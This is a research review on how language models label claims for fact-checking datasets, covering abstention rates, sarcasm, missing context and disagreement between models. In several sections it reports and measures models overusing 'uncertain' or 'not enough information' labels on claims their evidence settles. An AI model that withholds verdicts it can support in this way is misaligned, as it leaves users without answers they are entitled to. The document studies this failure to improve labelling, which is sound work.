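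Li and colleagues' review has limits. The adjudicators belonged to the research team, and another language model did a second reading that a person was meant to do. An author settled the 39 items on which that model and the human annotator differed. The 20 control items are a useful check for shared errors. The adjudicators agreed with the label on 18 and were undecided on 2, but finding no clear errors in a sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in six.

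Only the LIAR-New disputes in the table are between a model and professional fact-checkers' verdicts on real political claims. A fairer test of who was right would be to have other fact-checkers judge those 100 claims with the original dates and context, but without GPT-4's reasoning or PolitiFact's article.

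## Do models call too many claims uncertain?

Some models do. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of 61,514 claims, all of which fact-checkers had rated. Other models give firm verdicts on claims that their evidence can't settle.

An "uncertain" label can mean that the search found no evidence, that the evidence conflicts, that nobody could check the claim, or that the model had enough evidence to label the claim true or false but still labeled it uncertain. Only the last is clearly excess caution, but a count of uncertain labels includes all four.

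### How claims end up as uncertain

The number of claims labelled unverifiable depends on how hard someone looked for evidence. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024), two annotators searched a database of medical research for evidence on 1,448 claims from tweets. If the first results didn't help, they had three minutes to improve the search before labelling the claim unverifiable. They labelled 447 claims (31%) unverifiable. For about a fifth of these, they were confident that evidence existed but they hadn't found it. For about a quarter, they were confident that there was none, and for the rest they couldn't say. A poor search tool also makes a model use the label more often, and so does closed-book labelling, where the model can't search at all.

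Models label too many claims "not enough information" when the labeling scheme has no label for conflicting evidence. If one council page listed two closures of the Mill Street Bridge and another listed three, a model choosing between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" would probably pick the last, even though it has plenty of information.

A model is right to label a claim "uncertain" if nobody can check it, as with "What a disgrace". If there are many such claims, that suggests a weak filter earlier in the process, not an overcautious model.

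Whether a model declines to commit depends mostly on how strict it is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentence but called the men only "the pair". A small model accepted this as support, as AVeriTeC's annotators had. A larger model from the same family answered "not enough information" because the names were missing. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it more faithfully than the annotators would have.

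Many datasets, including MASH, use one label for several of these situations. Asking the model to record a reason for each uncertain label would take almost no extra effort and make the counts much easier to interpret.

### Prompts, evidence and fixed rules

The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) requires the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. According to the paper, a model without this rule treats missing evidence as contradiction and labels too many claims false. The rule is sensible, but the prompt also requires "insufficient" when the evidence covers only part of a claim, so a claim with three of its four details confirmed is labeled uncertain.

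The format of the evidence can also affect how often a model calls a claim uncertain. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 answered "not enough information" for 8.6% of claims that another model had generated from tables. It often gave insufficient data as the reason, but a manual review of 100 claims suggested that the problem was usually how the prompt presented the tables.

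Sometimes the model reaches a verdict but the surrounding software discards it. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which models propose and audit evidence, and fixed rules then derive the label. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the figures in the evidence were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three models that judged the claim directly all refuted it. The procedure gave no verdict because one rule blocked any numerical comparison when the claim didn't state the time period.

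The wording of a claim can also change the verdict. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on false claims about climate change. The researchers reworded the claims that each model had correctly labelled false so that they expressed uncertainty, for example by adding "may", turning them into questions or attributing them to vague sources. About 25% of the verdicts changed from false to something else. For wordings such as "it is believed that", the share was between 44% and 50%.

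The prompt offered only true and false, so this is not quite evidence that models overuse an uncertain label. "Not false" included "true" and any other reply, such as a repeat of the question. Some of the changes were also reasonable, since "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about people's beliefs. Van de Sande and colleagues take no position on which verdicts were right. The test also used only claims that the models had already called false, so verdicts could change in just one direction, and it did not include rewordings that added no uncertainty for comparison. Still, people on social media often hedge, so a labeller model may give different labels to two posts that spread the same falsehood if only one of them hedges.

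### How often models decline to answer

The 43% figure comes from *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* by Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025). They gave five models claims in 30 languages, but no evidence, and asked them to answer "true", "false" or, if they could not decide, "no verdict".

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on the rest | Correct, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
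| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |

The reported accuracy must leave out unanswered claims, since GPT-4o could not otherwise have scored above 57%. The last column is the share of all claims each model labeled correctly, calculated by multiplying its reported accuracy by the share of claims it answered. GPT-4o ranks first on reported accuracy but third on this measure.

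It is unclear whether 43% is too many. Fact-checkers had rated every claim, and Saju and colleagues had filtered out those that seemed impossible to verify, so few of the abstentions can be for uncheckable claims. But the models were given no evidence, and a model that lacks the facts should abstain. GPT-4o was wrong on more than a quarter of the claims it answered, and it would probably have been wrong more often on the rest. The small Llama model abstained on only 10% and got over a third of its verdicts wrong, so it arguably abstained too little. Saju and colleagues adjusted the prompt for each model, which may explain some of the differences between models. All five models are now old.

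The case that models are too cautious is stronger when they have the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open models 300 claims from AVeriTeC, each with the annotators' evidence mixed in with passages about other claims. By the dataset's labels, 105 claims were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough information and 45 had conflicting evidence.

| Model | Labelled "not enough information" | Of those, correct | Supported claims correct (of 105) | Refuted claims correct (of 105) | Conflicting claims correct (of 45) | All correct (of 300) |
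|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 93 | 33 | 72 | 74 | 7 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 151 | 38 | 44 | 73 | 1 | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 139 | 36 | 44 | 76 | 1 | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 218 | 42 | 19 | 38 | 0 | 99 |

Every model used "not enough information" at least twice as often as the dataset did, and most of those labels were wrong. The larger Qwen model used it 151 times, including for 59 of the 105 supported claims. It must also have used it for at least 22 of the 45 conflicting claims, because the supported, refuted and truly unsettled claims can account for at most 129 of the 151 uses.

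The larger models may call too many claims uncertain partly because of the set-up. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, switched off reasoning, and ran compressed versions of all four models. They suggest that a prompt written for the larger Qwen model might close the gap. The results don't show how the strongest commercial models would behave, but they show that supplying good evidence is not enough to prevent overuse of the "uncertain" label.

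An older experiment shows that the uncertain label can fall mostly on one kind of claim. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 40 political headlines:

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
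| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When the model was unsure, it often replied that the event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened. A likely explanation is that many false headlines are implausible enough to reject without looking anything up, whereas confirming a true one requires knowledge of the news. Current models with web search should do much better, but a model that can't look things up has the same problem with any event after its training.

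### Firm verdicts without evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the two Qwen models with the relevant evidence removed, leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B model still gave a firm verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the dataset's label (27 and 17), possibly because the models used memorized information or because a passage about another claim happened to help. The larger model gave fewer firm verdicts both with and without the relevant evidence, so it seems to have had a higher threshold for committing to a verdict rather than a better ability to judge when the evidence was sufficient.

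ChatGPT's early results on FEVER show the same error on a larger scale. Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task*, tried three prompts on about 20,000 claims, a third of which had the label "not enough information". They reported accuracy on all the claims and on the claims that remained after removing that third. Because the three labels are equally common, accuracy on the removed claims is three times the first figure minus twice the second:

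| Prompt | All claims | Supported and refuted claims | "Not enough information" claims (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | 52.0% | 55.1% | 46% |
| Give evidence, then choose | 53.0% | 68.8% | 21% |
| Write and answer five questions, then choose | 72.1% | 85.6% | 45% |

Asking ChatGPT for evidence made it better at labelling claims that have an answer but much worse at recognising claims that don't. It had no documents to consult, so it wrote the evidence from memory, which presumably made it less likely to conclude that there was none. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because FEVER's labels reflect Wikipedia as of June 2017 and ChatGPT may have learned the answer elsewhere.

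*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested an older kind of model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, on scientific and medical claims. The program that turned the model's scores into labels compared only the scores for support and contradiction and ignored the neutral score. As a result, it labelled 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence as supported or contradicted. For one claim, the neutral score made up 97% of the total, but the program still returned "support" because the support score was higher than the contradiction score. Three large language models labelled that claim correctly.

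Large language models are still worse at recognising missing evidence than contradiction. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on whether court opinions support the claims that cite them. Six were more than 90% accurate overall, but the models differed most on claims for which the opinion contained no support.

Model size doesn't reliably predict which way a model errs. In *Veri-R1* (2025), the larger versions of two small model families used "not enough information" less often than the smaller versions, the reverse of the pattern in the two Qwen 3.5 models. One of the larger versions, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled many of these claims refuted. The direction of error also depends on the dataset. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models labelled too many AVeriTeC claims refuted, but on a set of climate claims they answered "not enough information" when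 the evidence supported a claim in different words. Small changes to the prompt can also have a large effect. The Japanese models labelled nearly everything "supported" when the prompt included the chatbot's full answer.

A model can also abstain about as often as it should, but on the wrong claims. When DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models typically answered "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims. The right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, and the models often rated those claims and abstained on others. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a rating, it was right about 97% of the time, but it matched PolitiFact on only 85% of all claims, so most of its failures must have been abstentions. The models abstained nearly twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the search more often failed to find the right summary, so their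 abstentions were not entirely random.

### Labels between true and false

In the AVeriTeC test, the four models did worst on the "conflicting evidence" label, recognising 7, 1, 1 and 0 of the 45 conflicting claims. Other intermediate labels can be just as unreliable when models do use them.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied how GPT models tone down researchers' claims when revising their papers. To check whether the original claims were too strong, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare 482 claims from 20 papers with a sheet listing each paper's methods and results. The model labelled 52% supported, 28% not covered by the sheet, 15% interpretation and 5% overstated or contradicted. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same material, without seeing the model's labels.

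| The model's label | Claims checked | Both students agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 9 |
| Interpretation | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered | 8 | 4 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 12 | 0 |

The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the last row. A few of the 12 labels may have matched only one student's answer. With so few claims, the true rate of agreement could also be as high as about one in four, but even that would make the label nearly useless. Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

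The papers did contain overstated claims. Two other students read the full papers and checked 58 claims, most of which GPT-6 Astra appeared to have retracted in its revisions. They agreed that at least 20 of the 58 were overstated or contradicted. The judge model therefore seems to have applied a reasonable label to the wrong claims. Its prompt listed words such as "consistently" and "significantly" as possible signs of overstatement, and it may have labeled claims containing such words as overstated too readily, although nobody tested this.

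### What overuse does to a score

Suppose experts call 100 claims true, 100 false and 100 unverifiable. A labeller model gets all the unverifiable claims right but also moves 30 true and 20 false claims into that category:

| Experts' label | Model: true | Model: false | Model: unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| False | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Unverifiable | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The model labels 250 of the 300 claims correctly, or 83%, and kappa is 0.75, which many researchers would accept. Its "true" and "false" labels are always right, but only 100 of the 150 claims it labels unverifiable actually are, so that label's precision is 67%.

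If a test uses these labels as its reference, a system that labels every claim correctly scores 83%, while one that is overcautious about exactly the same claims scores 100%. A system that calls every claim unverifiable scores 50%, compared with 33% against the experts' labels.

### Removing the uncertain label

One remedy is to delete every claim that the model labelled uncertain. In the example, this leaves 150 claims with correct labels, so a perfect system would score 100%. But it removes 50 claims that experts could settle, and these are probably harder than average.

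Dropping the uncertain claims can also change the mix of true and false ones. Half of the 40 headlines that ChatGPT judged were true, but if we drop the 15 it was unsure about, only 7 of the remaining 25 are. Its accuracy would also rise from 53% to 84% without it getting any more headlines right. Dropping uncertain claims also changes which of the two Qwen models scores higher. The larger one is ahead if we count only the claims on which it gave a firm verdict (81% against 75%), but well behind if we count all 300. Accuracy on the answered claims therefore means little unless we also know what share of claims the model answered.

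Deleting claims labeled uncertain doesn't fix the opposite error, in which a model labels an unverifiable claim true or false. If a model had labeled 30 of the unverifiable claims false, they would stay in the dataset with that label, and a system that correctly gave no verdict on them would lose 30 points.

Researchers can instead stop offering the uncertain label, as MUCH did. This works best when every claim is known to have an answer. On FEVER's supported and refuted claims, a prompt that asked only for true or false was 80% accurate. The two simpler prompts that also offered "not enough information" were 55% and 69% accurate, and the prompt with five questions was 86% accurate. For the political headlines, forcing ChatGPT to choose between true and false did not improve its overall accuracy.

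Removing the "unverifiable" option is much riskier for claims that nobody has checked. In the example, the model would have to label all 150 of its "unverifiable" claims true or false. Even if it labeled the 50 checkable claims correctly, the other 100, a third of the dataset, would have labels unsupported by evidence, and users could not tell which ones they were.

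## Can a model tell when a post is sarcastic or missing its context?

A labeller has to know what the claim is before checking it against evidence. Sarcastic posts and posts missing their context are both hard to label because the words alone don't determine what the author meant.

Suppose another Ardleby resident writes on 9 March 2026: "Well done to the council. Mill Street Bridge open every single day this year!" The bridge has already closed twice that year. Read literally, the post claims that the bridge has been open every day since 1 January, which is false. If the resident is being sarcastic, the post is a complaint that the bridge keeps closing, which is fair. A model that labels the post "false" is right about the literal claim, but the resident may never have made that claim.

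Better evidence doesn't solve the problem. The closure notices prove the literal claim false, but they are also the best sign that the resident was being sarcastic, since a resident would probably know about them. However, a resident who had been away since Christmas could have written the same words sincerely.

Sarcasm can also turn a true sentence into a false claim. "Oh sure, they closed the bridge for *repairs*" is literally true if the town did close it for repairs, but the writer means that the town had some other reason. A model that misses the sarcasm would label the post "true" even though the claim it implies is false.

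Reversing the label of every sarcastic post wouldn't work either, because often only part of a post is ironic. In "Closed twice already, what a triumph", the number of closures is meant literally.

### Choosing which reading to label

Dataset builders therefore have to decide whether a label describes a post's intended or literal reading. The intended reading makes more sense for a study of what people believe or assert. The literal reading may be better for a study of how falsehoods spread, because a joke can lose its tone when someone copies it. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) classes satirical news as a form of misinformation because readers can misinterpret it, even though its publishers mean it as humour. Either choice is defensible, but if a dataset mixes them, its labels mean different things for different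 posts.

Another option is to give sarcasm its own category. *POLygraph* (Dzienisiewicz, Graliński and colleagues, 2024) does this in one part of a Polish fake-news dataset. Annotators read tweets about news articles and chose one of six labels for each tweet: its author definitely thought the article false, probably thought it false, probably thought it true, definitely thought it true, made no claim about it, or was being sarcastic. These labels describe the author's attitude rather than the truth of the tweet, but the same approach would work for truth labels.

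Labeling sarcastic tweets as a separate category prevents anyone from taking them at face value, but it loses information. Someone who responds to an article with "Yes, and I'm the Queen of Poland" clearly thinks the article is false, and the label "sarcasm" doesn't record that.

The "sarcasm" label also rarely remained after the annotators' answers were combined, because a tweet kept it only if every annotator had chosen it. If three annotators chose "sarcasm" and a fourth thought the author probably considered the article false, the final label was "probably false". If the fourth saw no claim, it was "no claim". The published label counts cover 2,793 of the 5,082 records and include only 44 labelled "sarcasm". That count is a poor guide to how common sarcasm is, because the rule excludes every case that any annotator doubted.

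The other part of the dataset treats satire differently. Its annotators answered 19 questions about each article, one of which let them classify false information as satire that isn't meant to mislead. But the final label depends only on whether most annotators found false information in the text. A satirical article with made-up events therefore gets the label "fake news", even if every annotator recognised it as satire.

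### How often people agree that something is sarcastic

In *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. They counted a tweet as sarcastic if its intended meaning differed from its literal wording. All three agreed on 80.4% of the tweets, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.526.

These figures imply that only about one label in six was "sarcastic". The annotators disagreed on roughly 195 tweets, so all three can have called at most about 100 others sarcastic. Most of the agreement was therefore about tweets that nobody found sarcastic, and when one annotator detected sarcasm, at least one of the others usually didn't.

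As with truth labels, some of these disagreements are probably mistakes and others are fair readings of the same post.

### How well models recognise sarcasm and satire

The available studies test whether models can recognise or explain sarcasm and satire, without having them label claims as true or false. The results suggest how often a model might misread a post it is labelling, but not how many of its labels would be wrong as a result.

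*Semantic Web and Creative AI*, a summer-school report edited by De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues (2025), describes an early test from 2023. Students gave ChatGPT 50 sarcastic news headlines and 50 ordinary ones. It classified 28 of the sarcastic headlines and 43 of the ordinary ones correctly, so it was much more likely to miss sarcasm than to see it in ordinary news.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, used newer models on a larger scale. GPT-4o and Llama 3 labelled transcripts of 11,024 utterances from a podcast known for its sarcasm. The models disagreed on 2,884 (26%), giving a kappa of about 0.44. Two PhD students in phonetics then reviewed the disputed utterances, and a third person settled their disagreements. The students' kappa was 0.58, which is respectable given that they saw only disputed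 cases, but they had read the models' explanations, which may have influenced them. Nobody reviewed the 8,140 utterances on which the models agreed, so any sarcasm that both models missed is still labelled as sincere.

Even a correct sarcasm label doesn't determine whether a claim is true, as one of the disputed utterances shows. A host remarks that the speakers are usually "separated by oceans and stars" but are now in the same space. The reviewers labelled this sarcastic because of its playful tone and dramatic wording. But the hosts were recording in person for the first time, so the factual part of the remark was true and meant literally.

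Li and colleagues also measured what happens when other systems learn from a model's sarcasm labels. This experiment used dialogue from TV shows that already had human labels. GPT-4o's labels had a macro-F1 of 0.675 against the human ones. The researchers then trained small text classifiers on different sets of labels:

| Labels used for training | F1 of the text classifier |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.691 |
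| GPT-4o's labels, with humans settling disagreements between models | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o's labels alone | 0.602 |

Human review of the disputed cases therefore recovered a bit more than half of the loss. The exact gap is uncertain, because the test set had only 240 utterances and each score could easily be off by five or six points. Part of the gap may also exist because annotators based some labels on facial expressions and gestures, which were not included in the models' input.

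Models make fairly predictable mistakes with sarcasm. *Sarc7* (2025) sorts sarcasm into seven types, including polite, self-deprecating and deadpan. When models misclassified deadpan remarks, they usually labelled them sincere, and vice versa. This makes sense because deadpan sarcasm, by definition, has few signs of sarcasm in its wording. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which tests models on posts with images, gives the example of a post saying that a welcome centre is "hopping today". One method took the post literally and missed the likely contrast with a quiet building, while another relied too much on hashtags.

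### Satire and current models

Newer models still do badly at recognising satire when they see only one sentence. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites, with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by generic tags. The dataset also includes versions in which parts of each sentence are in English, German, French or Italian, and human annotators checked a small set of these. The table gives macro-F1, on which random guessing would score about 0.5 at most.

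| Model | Original Romanian sentences | Checked mixed-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.713 | 0.596 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.681 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 0.611 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.583 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 0.591 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.702 | 0.618 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 0.783 | 0.726 |

GPT-6 Astra did no better than the older GPT-5, which suggests that general ability isn't the main constraint here. But the differences between the models are too small to rank them. The 391 sentences in the checked set are all variants of 50 originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

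The task is also harder than labelling a typical post, because much political satire depends on who is supposed to have said or done something, and the dataset removes that information. The improvement from training shows that the sentences still contain usable clues, although some may be stylistic habits of particular publications.

Models do far better with whole articles. Gupta and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models 100 articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and asked what each article was satirising and how. With a basic prompt, the models scored 4.91 and 4.98 out of 5 for their explanations, and 4.08 and 4.48 for identifying the real person, event or habit behind the joke. Four small open models scored only about 2 for identifying what was behind the joke. They often restated the article's invented characters and events as fact, an error that would produce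 a wrong truth label.

The prompts identified the articles as satire, so these scores don't measure how often the GPT models would notice it on their own. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers without a verified account of the real events, and human raters checked only answers from one of the small models. Still, the results suggest that a strong model with the full text can usually work out what a satirist means once it is looking for satire. A labelling prompt should therefore have the model check whether a post is sarcastic or satirical before it judges whether the post is true.

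### When rewriting removes the tone

Many projects rewrite posts as neutral claims before labelling them, which may remove the signs of sarcasm before the text reaches the labeller model. The resident's post about the bridge could become "The Mill Street Bridge in Ardleby was open every day between 1 January and 9 March 2026." This claim is easy to check, but it leaves out "Well done to the council" and the exclamation mark, which were the only signs of sarcasm in the text.

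The labeller model will correctly label the rewritten claim "refuted". Human annotators who see only the rewritten claim will agree, so the validation sample won't reveal that the resident didn't intend to make that claim. To catch the error, someone has to compare the claim with the original post.

Nobody seems to have measured how often rewriting does this. The podcast study offers some indirect evidence, since turning speech into a transcript also removes tone. GPT-4o and Llama 3 received only the words, while the human reviewers paid special attention to intonation. But when Li and colleagues trained classifiers on human-labelled TV dialogue, adding audio to the text raised F1 only from 0.691 to 0.708. Either the words contained most of the useful cues, or the classifiers made poor use of the audio, which they received as averages over each utterance. Rewriting probably does more damage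 than transcription because it changes the words too.

It is safest to deal with sarcasm during rewriting, when the model still has the original post. The prompt can ask for the claim the author intended, plus a note if the post seems sarcastic. For the resident's post, this might produce "The Mill Street Bridge closed on at least one day between 1 January and 9 March 2026". If the model can't tell whether the author was serious, it should mark the post as ambiguous instead of choosing a reading. Keeping the original post in the dataset takes little effort and lets people check the model's decision later.

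### Missing speakers, dates, images and threads

A sincere post can be just as hard to interpret without its context. The LIAR statement "I said no to these big bank bailouts" could be true of one politician and false of another. In another, the speaker credits their home state with creating 40% of new American jobs since June 2009, without naming the state. A caption may make no sense without its photo, and a reply such as "No, it was twice" makes no claim without the post above it.

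These cases differ from claims with too little evidence. If nobody knows which senator a post refers to, there is no single claim for the evidence to support or refute.

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* measured how common this is in a newer set of 1,957 PolitiFact claims, LIAR-New. Annotators saw only the text of each claim and chose one of three labels:

- "Possible" means that the claim is clear, or that the missing context makes little difference. An example is that a named senator said at a press conference that the earth is flat. The annotator doesn't need to know which press conference it was.
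- "Hard" means that important context is missing but someone might be able to recover it. An example is that a named senator opposes "the $15 million cut".
- "Impossible" means that nobody could recover the context, as with "The senator said the earth is flat", or that the text makes no claim, as with the heading "On redistricting".

Nearly a quarter of the claims (449) were labeled "impossible", 581 "hard" and 927 "possible". The boundaries between these labels aren't sharp. In a first attempt with only "possible" and "impossible", two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 claims (kappa 0.312), and more than half of the dataset counted as impossible. The researchers then added the "hard" label and a third annotator, but before discussion, one annotator still chose "possible" and another "impossible" on 342 claims.

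GPT-4 judged the claims without web search. In one test it had to answer true or false, and in another it could also say it was uncertain or lacked context.

| Annotators' label | Claims | Matched PolitiFact when it had to answer | Uncertain when it had the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 91% | 248 (27%) |
| Hard | 581 | 74% | 352 (61%) |
| Impossible | 449 | 71% | 306 (68%) |

GPT-4 could therefore often tell when context was missing, but it still gave a verdict on about a third of the impossible claims. Its uncertainty was also a poor guide to which claims were impossible, since only 306 of its 906 uncertain answers were about impossible ones. This is partly because the uncertain option covered both claims that lacked context and claims GPT-4 understood but couldn't judge. The claims date from after most of its training data, so it may have understood many of them but not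 known the answer.

Matching PolitiFact on 71% of claims that are impossible to judge shows that a model is good at guessing the label, but doesn't show that it understood them. About 85% of all the claims in LIAR-New are false when the six ratings are split into two, so a program that always answered "false" would do better overall than GPT-4 did (81%). GPT-4 also seemed to fill some gaps by assuming that a claim was about the United States, which is a good guess for PolitiFact's claims but a bad one for claims from most of the world.

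Current models with search can recover much more context than GPT-4, which is several generations old, but no model can work out which senator someone meant if the text fits dozens of them.

### How common the problem is across datasets

Thibault and colleagues checked for missing context much more widely. Their eight experts reviewed 1,230 claims, about 42 from each of 29 datasets. They sorted the claims into those a model could judge from the text and its own knowledge, those that also required a web search, and those that even a search couldn't settle. Every expert put at least half the claims in the last two groups.

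The last group is the more serious problem for labelling, because searching for evidence doesn't fix it. For example, without a place and a date, the claim that COVID-19 cases were rising because testing was rising could be true of one outbreak and false of another. Thibault and colleagues considered a dataset acceptable if a search could settle at least 75% of its claims, a standard they call generous. Only a handful of the 29 datasets met it. One was FEVER, whose annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and so had little reason to leave out names.

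The experts agreed with each other on 76.9% of the claims they had in common, with an average kappa of 0.519. A majority vote would be a mistake because one annotator can show that a claim is ambiguous by thinking of two situations in which it would have different labels, even if everyone else missed the ambiguity. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated the share of usable claims twice, once counting disputed claims as usable and once as unusable, and averaged the results.

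Missing context helps explain why some datasets are harder than others, but it is much less useful for predicting individual errors. When GPT-4o judged claims with web search, it did better on datasets with more usable claims (a correlation of 0.56). Within the combined data, a claim's usability predicted whether GPT-4o would get it right only slightly better than chance. A model can guess correctly on an ambiguous claim or get a clear one wrong for many other reasons.

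Researchers can avoid much of this problem by saving the speaker, date, image and surrounding thread with each post, since these are usually available when they collect it. A model can then use these details to write a claim that makes sense on its own, or annotators can use them to check whether a model's claim does. Thibault and colleagues found that only a small fraction of datasets include even the date.

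Some claims are unclear even with all their context. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe one by the British politician Keir Starmer about living standards. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact knew who made the claim but still couldn't tell which period or measure of living standards he meant. If a model labels such a claim true or false, the label depends on a period and a measure that the claim doesn't specify, and the dataset should at least record which ones the model used.

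## How much does the label depend on which model is asked?

Two models can label the same claim differently, even when the claim is clear. A dataset labeled by only one model doesn't show which labels would differ with another model.

Lenz Research measured how much the label depends on the model, using five leading models of mid-2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The study's first author is the chief executive of Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform and benefits if people conclude that asking a single chatbot isn't enough. But Lenz has published the verdicts, so anyone can check the counts.

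All five models could search the web. They judged claims that users had sent to the platform, which Lenz's software had rewritten in neutral wording. The prompt gave the date of submission, defined the five verdicts from True to False, and asked for brief reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Fable 5 failed on 145 of the 1,000 claims, and Lenz substituted answers from an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, for all but three of them. This left 997 claims with five verdicts each:

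| The five verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 365 | 37% |
| Four the same | 246 | 25% |
| Three the same | 274 | 27% |
| No verdict chosen by three models | 112 | 11% |

Lenz's headline figure is that the models disagreed on 632 claims (63%), but on 400 of those the verdicts were at most one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. On the other 232 (23% of all claims), at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart, and on 34 (3%) one model answered True and another False. Krippendorff's alpha, weighted so that smaller disagreements count less, was 0.77. Krippendorff recommends relying on labels only when alpha is at least 0.80.

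Without human labels, the study can't show which model is most accurate, but it does limit how accurate they can be on average. If each claim has one correct verdict, at most 3,855 of the 4,985 verdicts (77%) can be right, which would happen if the most common verdict for each claim were correct. This limit is less worrying than it sounds, because some claims fit two neighbouring verdicts about equally well.

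Some of the widest splits seem to come from the wording of the claim. For "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini answered True, Fable and Grok Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar False. The answer may depend on whether a general ban counts if a country has no criminal penalty for breaking it. Others are harder to excuse. Senate votes are on the public record, but for a claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran, Fable and Gemini answered True, GPT and Sonar Mostly False, and Grok False.

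### How often each model answers "True"

Gemini and Grok chose the same verdict on 76% of claims, the most of any pair, and Gemini and Sonar on only 49%. Grok and Sonar matched on 53%, about as often as the same two companies' bots did in *@Grok Is This True?*. The models' overall use of the labels explains much of this:

| Model | True | Mostly True | Mixed | Mostly False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
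| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 26% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 18% |

Gemini labeled claims True almost twice as often as Sonar. The models differ less in their combined share of True and Mostly True, which ranges from 60% (Sonar) to 73% (Grok). The combined share of False and Mostly False varies even less, from 23% to 28%. The models seem to differ less on which way a claim leans than on how many small flaws a "True" claim may have.

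The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for counting the claims that are entirely true, but much less for estimating the share that are mostly or entirely false. Models that produce similar totals can still disagree about individual claims.

When the other four models had a majority label, Sonar matched it least often, on 63% of claims, and Fable most often, on 86%. These rates don't measure accuracy, since Sonar may be making more mistakes or may be finding caveats that the others miss.

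Lenz also ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement may be random variation.

### The earlier version of the study

Lenz Research published an earlier version in May 2026 using a different set of 1,000 claims, on which the models agreed much less. They were not unanimous on 67% of claims, and alpha was 0.64. On 21% of claims, at least one model answered True and another False, compared with 3% in the later version.

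It would be tempting to conclude that better models had nearly eliminated the problem, but Lenz changed almost everything between the two versions:

| | May version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | True, Mostly True, Misleading, False | True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False, False |
| Definitions in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Reasoning before the verdict | No | Yes |
| Models with web search | Two of five | All five |
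| Models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, Sonar Pro | The five above |

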